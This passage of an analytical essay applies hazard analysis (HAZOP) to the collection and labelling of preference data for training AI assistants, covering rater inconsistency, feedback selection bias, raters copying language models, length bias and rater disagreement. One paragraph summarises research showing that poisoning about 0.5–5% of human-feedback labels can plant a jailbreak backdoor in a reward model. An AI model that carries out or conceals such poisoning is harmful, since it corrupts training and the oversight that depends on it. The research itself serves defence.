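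Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same answer to the same prompt, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, people may have given different scores because the texts differed. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are compared. It was 55% in a robustness check with a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

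The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one, for example, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Someone who rates such a pair 15 points apart may simply have been paying attention. A stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and cases where someone rated the prompt the researchers considered less harmful as more harmful by over 15 points. By that count, there are 78 inconsistencies, or 12%.

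In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request with the same aim, worded as manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. Other people tended the same way, though less strongly, and the average ratings were 79.6 for the first request and 64.7 for the second. The researcher who compared the two requests judged them equivalent. If they are, the wording has introduced a systematic bias.

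Another pair is about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security flaws. Here 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, compared with 24% for the reactor, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual changes cancelled out. A developer who counted only inconsistent raters would see hardly any difference between the two cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases into their four types and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine preference. These proportions cannot be generalised to all labels, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The sorting also depends on their own view of what people could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might hold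 about them. But PRISM showed people up to four answers side by side at the start of a conversation, so the person who scored the "Hello" reply 10, 50 and 100 may have been comparing it with different answers each time.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistency changes a developer's results. For each PluriHarms rater, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. On average, the more consistent half of the raters judged the prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is linked to leniency, and so is not random noise.

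The link may have a more innocent explanation. PluriHarms contains mild and serious prompts on the same themes, so someone who carefully tells them apart will vary more within a theme, and be measured as less consistent, than someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90. Verdicts in this dataset also flip easily. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases and aimed to place 64% of the prompts at the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in ratings can change which side of 50 the majority falls on.

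The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that draws five raters at a time. Counting only the more consistent raters flipped the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and counting only the less consistent ones flipped it for 11. The two results add up to 28 of 150, close to the published figure, so removing inconsistent raters may account for only part of it.

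Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering the labels would improve one. They also studied ratings, whereas most preference labels are choices between two answers. If a person scores two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, both ratings have dropped by 20 points, but the person still prefers the same answer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a little evidence about how stable people's choices are. Ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that developers lose useful information when they reduce a graded preference to a win or a loss.

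In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the study used a technique from psychology and presented the rejected answer on the explanation page as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. This casts doubt on treating a written justification as proof of a considered choice. It does not show that the original labels were wrong, because people chose before the swap. Someone can choose sensibly and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose.

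Wu also trained reward models after randomly reversing increasing shares of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. The experiment shows how easily unstable labels could be missed, but not how many there are, because Wu chose the shares to reverse.

A developer can look for unstable labels fairly cheaply by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 labelling job costs $250. But repetition will not reveal a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Such a rater's labels are consistent, so the developer can recognise the problem only by comparing them with a stated intent.

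### Starting without a specification of human values

The need for a stated intent leads to an objection to using HAZOP on preference data at all:

1. Guidewords produce deviations only from a stated intent.
2. The intent of preference labels is to capture what people value.
3. Nobody has an agreed specification of what people value.
4. So a HAZOP of preference data cannot start.

The third premise resembles an argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of documentation on how AI systems should behave and what errors are acceptable. Byrnes says high-reliability engineers begin by understanding exactly what a thing should do in every situation they care about. For example, a sensor must report a measurement at fixed intervals,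 with noise no higher than a set limit.

Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could write a specification for it, since its value would lie in doing things that nobody had thought of. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud-computing business. Byrnes still considers engineering discipline the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. He suspects that the specification would have to cover the AI's motives rather than its actions, and he doesn't know how to write one that does.

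His subject is future AGI, and he discusses neither HAZOP nor preference labels. One commenter on the essay notes that companies already write enormous specifications for today's assistants, with sections on matters such as medical advice. But these record a company's policy, which the rest of the world need not agree with, so the third premise still holds. The first premise also seems right, since even Menon and Rainer's ethical version of HAZOP, which replaces the specification with the user's expectations, needs a baseline for identifying deviations.

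The second premise is much weaker, because it gives every step the purpose of the whole system. The team that examines a cooling line has to know how much water it should deliver, but doesn't have to decide whether the world needs the chemical. The steps in a preference-data pipeline also have narrow purposes. The software should save the choice that the rater made. A rater who compares two answers about warfarin should have looked up the interaction first. The same rater should usually make the same choice when shown the same pair a week later. A team can find failures in any of these steps without a theory of human values.

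Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

A developer can write a workable definition of what a label should record even when the judgement is contested. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups and gave them the same 200 Twitter posts to mark as hateful or not. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the group that answered by personal feeling scored 0.20 and the group with detailed guidelines scored 0.78. A third group, which was told to apply "the criteria for hate speech" but received only a short definition, scored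 0.15, so the detail raised agreement. High agreement doesn't make the guidelines right, and marking posts is simpler than comparing two answers. But the experiment shows that people with different views can follow the same narrow instruction.

Knowing which instruction a rater was following also helps. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guidelines behind each label, a link that most annotation methods lose. If the rater in the warfarin case had cited a guideline on accuracy, the developer could see that two guidelines conflicted. Without that record, the rater looks careless about tone.

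When a commenter on his essay suggested making AI systems extremely reliable at small, well-defined jobs, Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. That is better than nothing, but people will drive the car fast in cold rain. The comparison has some force for preference data too, because every step of a pipeline could fulfil its narrow intent and the assistant could still behave badly on prompts unlike any that the raters saw. Nobody can derive a labelling instruction from a description of a good assistant the way an engineer can calculate the flow in a cooling line from the heat that the reactor gives off. The instructions may therefore be poor even if a team finds no deviations from them.

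Sometimes the team will find that no intent exists, even for a single step. The guidelines in the warfarin case might ask for accuracy and a gentle tone without ranking them. The team then can't tell whether the choice of A is a deviation, but it can record that the ranking is missing and assign someone to set it before labelling begins. OpenAI made such a decision for InstructGPT when it told raters to put helpfulness first in the training data. The ranking is debatable, but raters knew what to do when the criteria conflicted.

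## Known faults in collecting and labelling

Once a step of the pipeline has a stated intent, a team can look for departures from it. Researchers have already found many without using guidewords, and a HAZOP should at least be able to find those too. Some come from the raters, prompts and feedback that a developer collects, and others arise when a rater compares two answers.

### Who answers, and about what

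Nobody appears to have published a list that matches collection faults to guidewords, but plausible matches are easy to suggest:

| Fault | Guideword and deviation | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are unlike the people whose views the labels should reflect | PART OF: only some groups take part | Systematic |
| Prompts are unlike the ones that users will send | PART OF: only some topics appear | Systematic |
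| Feedback comes only from users who choose to click | PART OF: only some users respond; LATE: the click comes after the answer that earned it | Systematic |
| A language model does the rater's work | OTHER THAN: a model's judgement replaces a person's | Systematic |
| Someone gives false labels on purpose | REVERSE: the label favours the worse answer | Systematic |

Developers usually hire raters through a vendor or a crowdwork platform rather than sampling them at random from the public. If people who like a breezy tone are overrepresented among those raters, the labels will be biased towards that tone.

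In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to measure how the choice of raters affects a model. They used a lottery procedure developed for citizens' assemblies to select 145 raters from the PRISM dataset who roughly matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. GPT-5.2 then ranked the two models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had drawn up for an earlier project. The model trained on the panel's comparisons ranked higher 61.8% of the time, despite having a tenth of the data.

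A third model, trained on everyone's comparisons but with more weight given to raters whom the lottery was more likely to pick, beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time. Sana and colleagues prove that this weighting is equivalent, on average over many panels, to training on a panel, so representation alone probably doesn't explain all of the larger gap. Their main experiment used a single panel, and because they gave every model the same number of training steps, the panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. When they trained it for fewer steps, the models still came out in the same order. The safest reading is that the choice of raters has some effect, but its size is uncertain.

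Whether that effect is a fault depends on the purpose of the labels. Coyne considers worries about representation misplaced if raters are only extending the developer's own judgement. Where representation matters, a developer can correct for an unrepresentative group of raters only if someone recorded who they were. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare different models' answers. The site collects no personal details, to protect privacy and make participation easy, so nobody can reweight its votes by age or profession.

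Prompts can be just as unrepresentative. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes from LMArena, a site where visitors see answers from two models and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI. The question of how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry" appeared 205 times, with minor variations. A reward model trained on such data would learn more about the preferences of programmers than about those of people who need help with other subjects, such as tax.

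A site's design can also exclude some kinds of prompts. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMArena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. The French site may publish any prompt, so its users avoid confidential matters, and its data contains few prompts about law and healthcare. The software works as designed in both cases, so a team would notice the missing class of prompts only by applying PART OF to the prompts.

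Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset, even though there was little to judge. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary and therefore as noise, but such non-attitudes would bias the data if voters tended to pick the friendlier or longer greeting.

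### Feedback from users who choose to click

Some developers train models on the reactions of ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart emojis that people attach to a chatbot's answers. Such feedback is cheap to collect and comes from real users with real questions, but few users give any. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

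A small sample would be enough if it were random, but people tend to click when something has delighted or annoyed them, and the clicks alone aren't enough to tell how strong this tendency is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the clicks for Anthropic's assistant Claude in October 2024 were thumbs-up. About 76% of the answers were satisfactory if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, but about 94% were if dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click.

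*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a commercial system for which the raw clicks suggested that 34% of the answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. The corrected figure is itself a model's output, and its accuracy is unknown. The paper also reports a simulation in which GPT-4's scores stood in for the true quality of each answer and a program decided which answers received a click. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's correction was off by 4 to 13 points when given rough prior knowledge of how often users click each button, but similar corrections without this knowledge were off by 22 to 33. Morandi and Viswanathan chose the strength of the bias, so the simulation shows how large the error could be, but not how large it usually is.

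The direction of the bias may also vary between channels. In public chat logs, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages often contained complaints but seldom praise, whereas most feedback clicks on Claude were positive. The products and kinds of feedback differ, but a developer would be unwise to assume that feedback always skews towards dissatisfied users.

Bias can also come from when people click. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also clicked at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common, which encouraged sycophancy. Meta's engineers did not train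 directly on these predictions and used them only as an additional score when selecting training examples.

### Raters who hand the work to a model

A rater paid per task can save time by asking a language model for the answer. Most evidence of this comes from writing tasks. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, about a third of 161 workers on the platform Prolific appeared to have used a model to summarise a scientific abstract. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers asked some of them not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of the 31 workers identified by the strictest test, only 11 admitted using a model.

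In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-generated text. The most common clues were a typical AI style and unusually fast work. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

A preference label is just a choice of A or B, so it has no style that could show a rater copied it from a language model. Comparing raters with one another doesn't expose copiers either, because they agree with each other very well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a different test in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer has a language model label the same items, then looks only at those to which it gave the same label, say A. Among these, two people who read the answers will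 agree more often when their labels are for the same item than when they are for different items. A rater's score is based on this difference. A copier chooses A every time, so the copier's score is close to zero.

In tests on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, the method was more robust on mixed crowds than the alternatives. It is designed to detect raters who copy the model or answer at random on some of their items. Raters who form an opinion and then blend it with the model's are much harder to detect. The developer also needs a model that resembles the one the raters use.

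AI help can also shift labels when it is provided openly. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and pulled their labels towards the model's own. Grading a model against these labels raised its scores steeply in some categories. A developer who graded a model this way would get both biased data and inflated scores.

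Annotators sometimes have permission to use AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let them consult search engines and leading language models, and gave priority to pairs with an objectively better answer. This is sensible for checking a claim about a medicine, but it becomes a fault when the data is meant to record what people prefer, because raters who ask the same model all pass its leanings into the labels.

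### Deliberately false labels

A rater, a group of users who coordinate their clicks, or someone with access to the stored data could deliberately supply false labels. These malicious labels are more dangerous than the random reversals that Wu tested, because they all bias the data in the same direction on the same kind of prompt.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that poisoning about 0.5% of the data was enough to make a reward model unreliable in the targeted cases. The fault survived the rest of the training only when they poisoned around 5%. That is a high share of a large dataset, but two people could supply it in a workforce of 40, like the one OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, if everyone labels the same amount. Average accuracy would hardly change, so a developer has to check the labels by rater and by topic. The guideword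 REVERSE fits this fault, but PERTURBED, which Qi and colleagues added to cover attacks, fits it more directly.

### What sways a comparison

Even honest raters from a well-chosen pool can respond to the wrong things. The labelling faults could be matched to guidewords as follows:

| Fault | Guideword and deviation | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting count for more than content | MORE: preferred answers are longer than their content warrants | Systematic |
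| Confident wording hides mistakes | OTHER THAN: the rater judges tone in place of accuracy | Systematic |
| The order of the answers affects the choice | BEFORE, AFTER: the label depends on which answer comes first | Random if the software shuffles the answers, otherwise systematic |
| Raters hurry | LESS: too little time for each comparison | Random or systematic |
| Instructions change midway | OTHER THAN: some labels follow a different rule | Systematic |
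| Strain affects a whole workforce | AS WELL AS: the label records the rater's state as well as the answers | Systematic, if it occurs |

Length is easier to judge than content, so raters can treat it as a stand-in for quality. *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 LMArena analysis, estimated this effect by adding the length and formatting of each answer to the Bradley-Terry formula and fitting it to visitors' votes. In an otherwise even contest, a one-standard-deviation advantage in relative length raised the chance of winning from 50% to roughly 56%. Lists, headings and bold text had much smaller effects. Some of the preference for length may be reasonable, since longer answers often contain more information, but the calculation can't separate useful detail from padding.

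The problem persists in newer systems, although Lambert considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and correct than sycophancy. He also mentions "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. Meta's engineers routinely compare chosen with rejected answers for length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases. When one version of their chatbot used far too many emojis, they changed the annotators' instructions and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell.

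In a separate experiment, the reward model saw text with every emoji removed, so it could not reward emojis. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the earlier turns of the conversation. A HAZOP team that traced every stylistic excess back to the raters would have missed this cause.

A confident tone is harder to deal with than length because it is harder for a program to measure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers with varying degrees of assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The study also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

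The models of 2023 are out of date, but people may have changed less. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed participants a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations increased their trust even though the answers were no more accurate. The study measured trust, which may not translate directly into preference labels. Today's models make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder for raters to spot. Confident answers could therefore mislead raters less often than in 2023, but the wrong ones could be more convincing.

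The order of two answers seems to matter little when they appear side by side. In the LMArena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, the model labelled A won 35.8% and the model labelled B won 36.7%. If the site assigns models to the two positions at random, being in position B raised a model's share of the votes with a winner by about half a percentage point. This effect is tiny, though with nearly 100,000 such votes it is unlikely to be chance. The average could still hide larger effects that cancel out, for instance if some people favour the first answer and others the second.

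If a developer always puts the new model's answer second, any preference labellers have for the second position favours the new model. Randomly ordering the answers in each pair is an easy safeguard because it turns this systematic error into a random one that helps both models equally on average.

### Hurried raters and changing instructions

Checking an answer about drug interactions takes several minutes, and a rater who is paid by the pair earns nothing extra for it. Mason and Watts (2009) compared payment schemes on Amazon's crowdwork platform in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People did better work for less money when they had to meet a quota than when they earned a piece rate. The tasks were sorting images and solving word puzzles, so a similar effect on preference labels is plausible but not established.

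Haste can produce both noise and bias. A rater who clicks at random adds noise, while one who reads only the first line of each answer and picks the more confident one adds bias. Other rushed raters are likely to take the same shortcut. A developer who applies LESS to the time per comparison will easily find the fastest raters, but must then check which kinds of answer they favour.

Pooling labels collected under different instructions can hide raters' preferences. Suppose the instructions first put helpfulness ahead of caution, and raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. Halfway through the project, the developer puts caution first, and A's share drops to 20%. In the pooled data, A wins half of the comparisons, so a reward model would score the two answers equally, although raters had a clear preference under each rule. The remedy is to store the version of the instructions with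 every label.

Meta's engineers kept their instructions as stable as they could and credit this for the lack of conflict between newer and older batches of labels, but they had no comparison group with changing instructions. A change in instructions would also be hard to detect from the labels alone. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of that month's choices on fixed conversations but only 57.2% of October's. Training on the October batch raised the October figure to 72.1%. The drop occurred under nearly constant instructions, so a similar drop elsewhere wouldn't prove that someone had changed them.

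### Strain shared by a workforce

Most research on rater bias concerns lasting traits, such as age or politics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider whether the same person might judge differently after weeks of stressful work. They call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift. It harms the data when a label reflects the rater's condition instead of a stable judgement of the answers.

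One proposed fault is that emotional strain changes which answers raters prefer. The strain may carry over from time spent labelling violent or abusive material, or it may come from preference prompts about suicide, abuse or grief. Raters under strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over answers that move on to practical help. If raters work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material, their preferences could all shift in the same direction.

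Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that psychological strain changed any preference label, so the link is a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say that little is known about the conditions of preference raters. They make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

Their calculation does show that the effect, if real, need not be large to matter. Let p be the share of raters who would normally prefer the more comforting of two answers, f the fraction of labels given under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the preference. The share in the pooled data is then

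p + f × δ

Suppose unstrained raters prefer the comforting answer 50% of the time, strain raises that by 15 percentage points, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters. The comforting answer then wins 53% of the pooled comparisons, which raises its score from the reward model by 0.12. In the ideal case, further training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The odds rise by 13% if β is 1, but more than triple if β is 0.1. A three-point shift in the labels could therefore have a noticeable effect on an assistant, though real training rarely reaches the ideal case. All of these inputs are illustrative.

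Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional reassurance grows with time spent on distressing content. Only a company or vendor with records for each rater can test this. The other four concern finished models. For example, an affected model should respond with unusually strong reassurance to prompts about loss or loneliness but not to ordinary factual questions.

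One proposed audit would test models from the outside with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. An auditor would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure, for example, how early reassurance appears and how much of it there is compared with practical advice. The proposal also includes a pilot on three successive versions of one openly available model, but the pilot would test only whether the measurements work.

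The outside audit has a weakness that its designers partly acknowledge. It compares their hypothesis with a rival in which training makes a model equally warm on every subject. Few developers would want that, since a grieving person needs a different reply from someone converting miles to kilometres. A model could show the predicted pattern because its instructions called for it, or because perfectly relaxed raters preferred it. The audit could reveal an unusual emotional style, but not its cause.

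A developer could test for a rater state shift by showing raters some pairs twice, once early in a work shift and once late. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating pairs to find unstable labels. Random inconsistency would change choices in both directions. If a whole team moved towards the more comforting answers late in the work shift, that would be evidence of a rater state shift, although the developer would also have to rule out ordinary tiredness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after an analyst had allowed for changes in topic, model and instructions.

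### How many independent raters there really are

Shared conditions have a second effect, which is separate from any shift in the average. If raters' errors are correlated, each additional rater contributes less new information. Survey statisticians calculate the equivalent number of independent raters as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

where n is the number of raters and each gives one label. For 100 raters whose errors correlate at 0.1, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 100 / 10.9, or about 9. The margin of error grows accordingly. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the measured share is 5 percentage points with 100 independent raters and about 17 with the equivalent of nine.

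For raters who work in several groups, such as different vendors' offices, n in the denominator is the size of one group, and the numerator is the total number of raters:

| Raters in total | Raters in each group | Correlation within a group | Equivalent independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 345 |

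If errors by raters in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, hiring ten times as many people into that group adds the equivalent of less than one independent rater. Spreading the same 1,000 people over 50 small groups is far more effective, provided that errors in different groups are unrelated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who give the example with groups of 200, note that nobody has directly measured the within-group correlation among preference raters, so 0.1 is only a plausible value.

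Spreading raters across more groups improves precision but doesn't reduce a shift that affects every group. In the formula for strained raters, f × δ remains 3 percentage points whether the correlation is zero or 0.2. Adding groups would reduce the shift only if strain pushed some offices towards comforting answers and others away from them.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement between raters can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but it does not reliably reveal all these faults. It detects random clicking, while a shared bias can raise it, as in the career example. If every rater copied the same language model, agreement could approach 100% even though the dataset contained no human judgement.

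Keeping only the labels on which raters agree, a check meant to improve the data, can strengthen a bias that raters share. Suppose 60% of careful readers would prefer a concise answer, but a common liking for length reduces this to 40% among raters. The developer collects three labels for each of many such pairs and keeps only the unanimous ones. All three raters pick the concise answer in 6.4% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) and the long one in 21.6%. The long answer is therefore preferred in 77% of the remaining pairs, up from 60% of the labels before filtering.

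Meta's engineers tried this kind of filter on labels of how engaging an answer was. Reward models trained on unanimous labels did about as well as models trained on a single label per pair. Unanimous labels were much more useful for testing, because they revealed improvements that noise had hidden in the single labels. Unanimous labels, which the engineers describe as a stable ground truth, are more stable than single labels but still contain any bias that the three annotators share.

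To find a bias that raters share, a developer needs a comparison from outside the group. It can use raters from another vendor or country, as long as they don't have the same bias. To test for a bias toward longer answers, it can plant pairs in which the longer answer only repeats the shorter one in more words. Raters who consistently choose the longer answer in these pairs are responding to length, even if they agree with one another.

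## When raters disagree: error, ambiguity or different values

Raters who share a bias agree too much, but the more visible problem in most preference datasets is that raters disagree. Developers have often treated this disagreement as noise. Whether a disagreement is a deviation depends on its cause. If one rater pressed the wrong key, the dataset contains an error. But if the raters want different things from an assistant, both labels are correct, and a dataset that keeps only one is incomplete.

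### Four causes and how to tell them apart

The last two prompts in this table come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The other two are invented.

| Cause | Example | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater prefers the shorter answer but clicks on the longer one | Show the same rater the pair again without the earlier label; a slip rarely recurs |
| Unclear instruction | Asked for the more "helpful" reply to a bereaved user, one rater picks the more informative reply and another the more comforting one | Ask both raters what the instruction means; their explanations differ |
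| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes the database program in the first person, the other imitates its command line | Add what the user wanted to the prompt and collect new labels; the disagreement disappears |
| Conflict of values | A user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one answer lists some and the other rejects the idea | Repeat the comparison with clear instructions and full context; the same people still take opposite sides |

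*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), based on a literature review and interviews, has similar categories and adds a fifth, identity, for raters outside the population the developer wanted. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Retraining a rater helps with slips but not with a prompt that lacks information.

A developer could easily misread a rise in agreement after clarifying an instruction, because raters may have misunderstood the old version or may now be obeying a rule they dislike. Detailed guidelines raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, for example, but the raters' opinions about hate speech need not have changed. The test in the table therefore includes asking raters what they thought the instruction meant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews of this kind.

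### How much raters disagree

Reported agreement on preference pairs often falls between 60% and 80%. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of 59–68% for UltraFeedback, and *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% for its own data. These percentages are hard to compare because the agreement expected from guessing depends on the number of options. Two people guessing between A and B would agree on about half of the pairs. TaP's annotators could also choose a tie, and guessing among three equally popular options produces only 33% agreement.

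A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if they kept their overall habits, such as choosing A half the time, but ignored the content. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared pairs of arguments agreed 56% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.12. Alpha is a related statistic that also corrects for chance, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that it can be used with missing labels and more than two raters.

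Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all labels are the same. In one check on *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a remembered preference, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. But they gave almost every item the same label, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77% and kappa was −0.010. There were too few exceptions to show whether the annotators could agree on them. Similarly, when dangerous answers are rare, high raw agreement is little evidence that raters recognise the danger.

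None of these statistics shows why people disagree. Suppose 70% of labels favour the more concise answer. Every rater might pick it 70% of the time, or 70% of raters might always pick it and the rest never do. In both cases, two randomly chosen raters agree on 58% of pairs. To tell a noisy workforce from a divided one, a developer has to check whether each rater's labels are mixed or consistent, which requires keeping the rater identifiers.

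### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of paired answers. Four annotators compared the answers in each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs, and three to five scored the answers in each of HelpSteer2's 12,000. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between two ratings more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

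The researchers then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause. A pair could have several causes, and these were the main ones:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

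Zhang and colleagues may overstate the case when they conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, so if an annotator misclicked on a pair of answers of different lengths, the disagreement would look like a dispute about length. When three of them classified the same examples, they agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Some of the disagreement between people probably also comes from instability in each person's own judgments, which Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM.

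Random slips probably don't explain all of the disagreement. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators considered one answer significantly better while others considered the other significantly better. Most of the causes in the table are fairly mundane. A developer could add a formatting option to satisfy both people who prefer bullet points and people who prefer paragraphs, but that would not help two people who disagree about whether the assistant should explain how to hit a dog.

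Some disagreement arises only because the developer asks for a single winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one answer, so keeping only the most popular answer would discard others with majority support.

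The 79% is less striking than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure is good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, but weak evidence that the discarded answers represent distinct cultural outlooks. Chua and colleagues have to rely on participants' written reasons to support that second claim.

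### How pooling picks a winner

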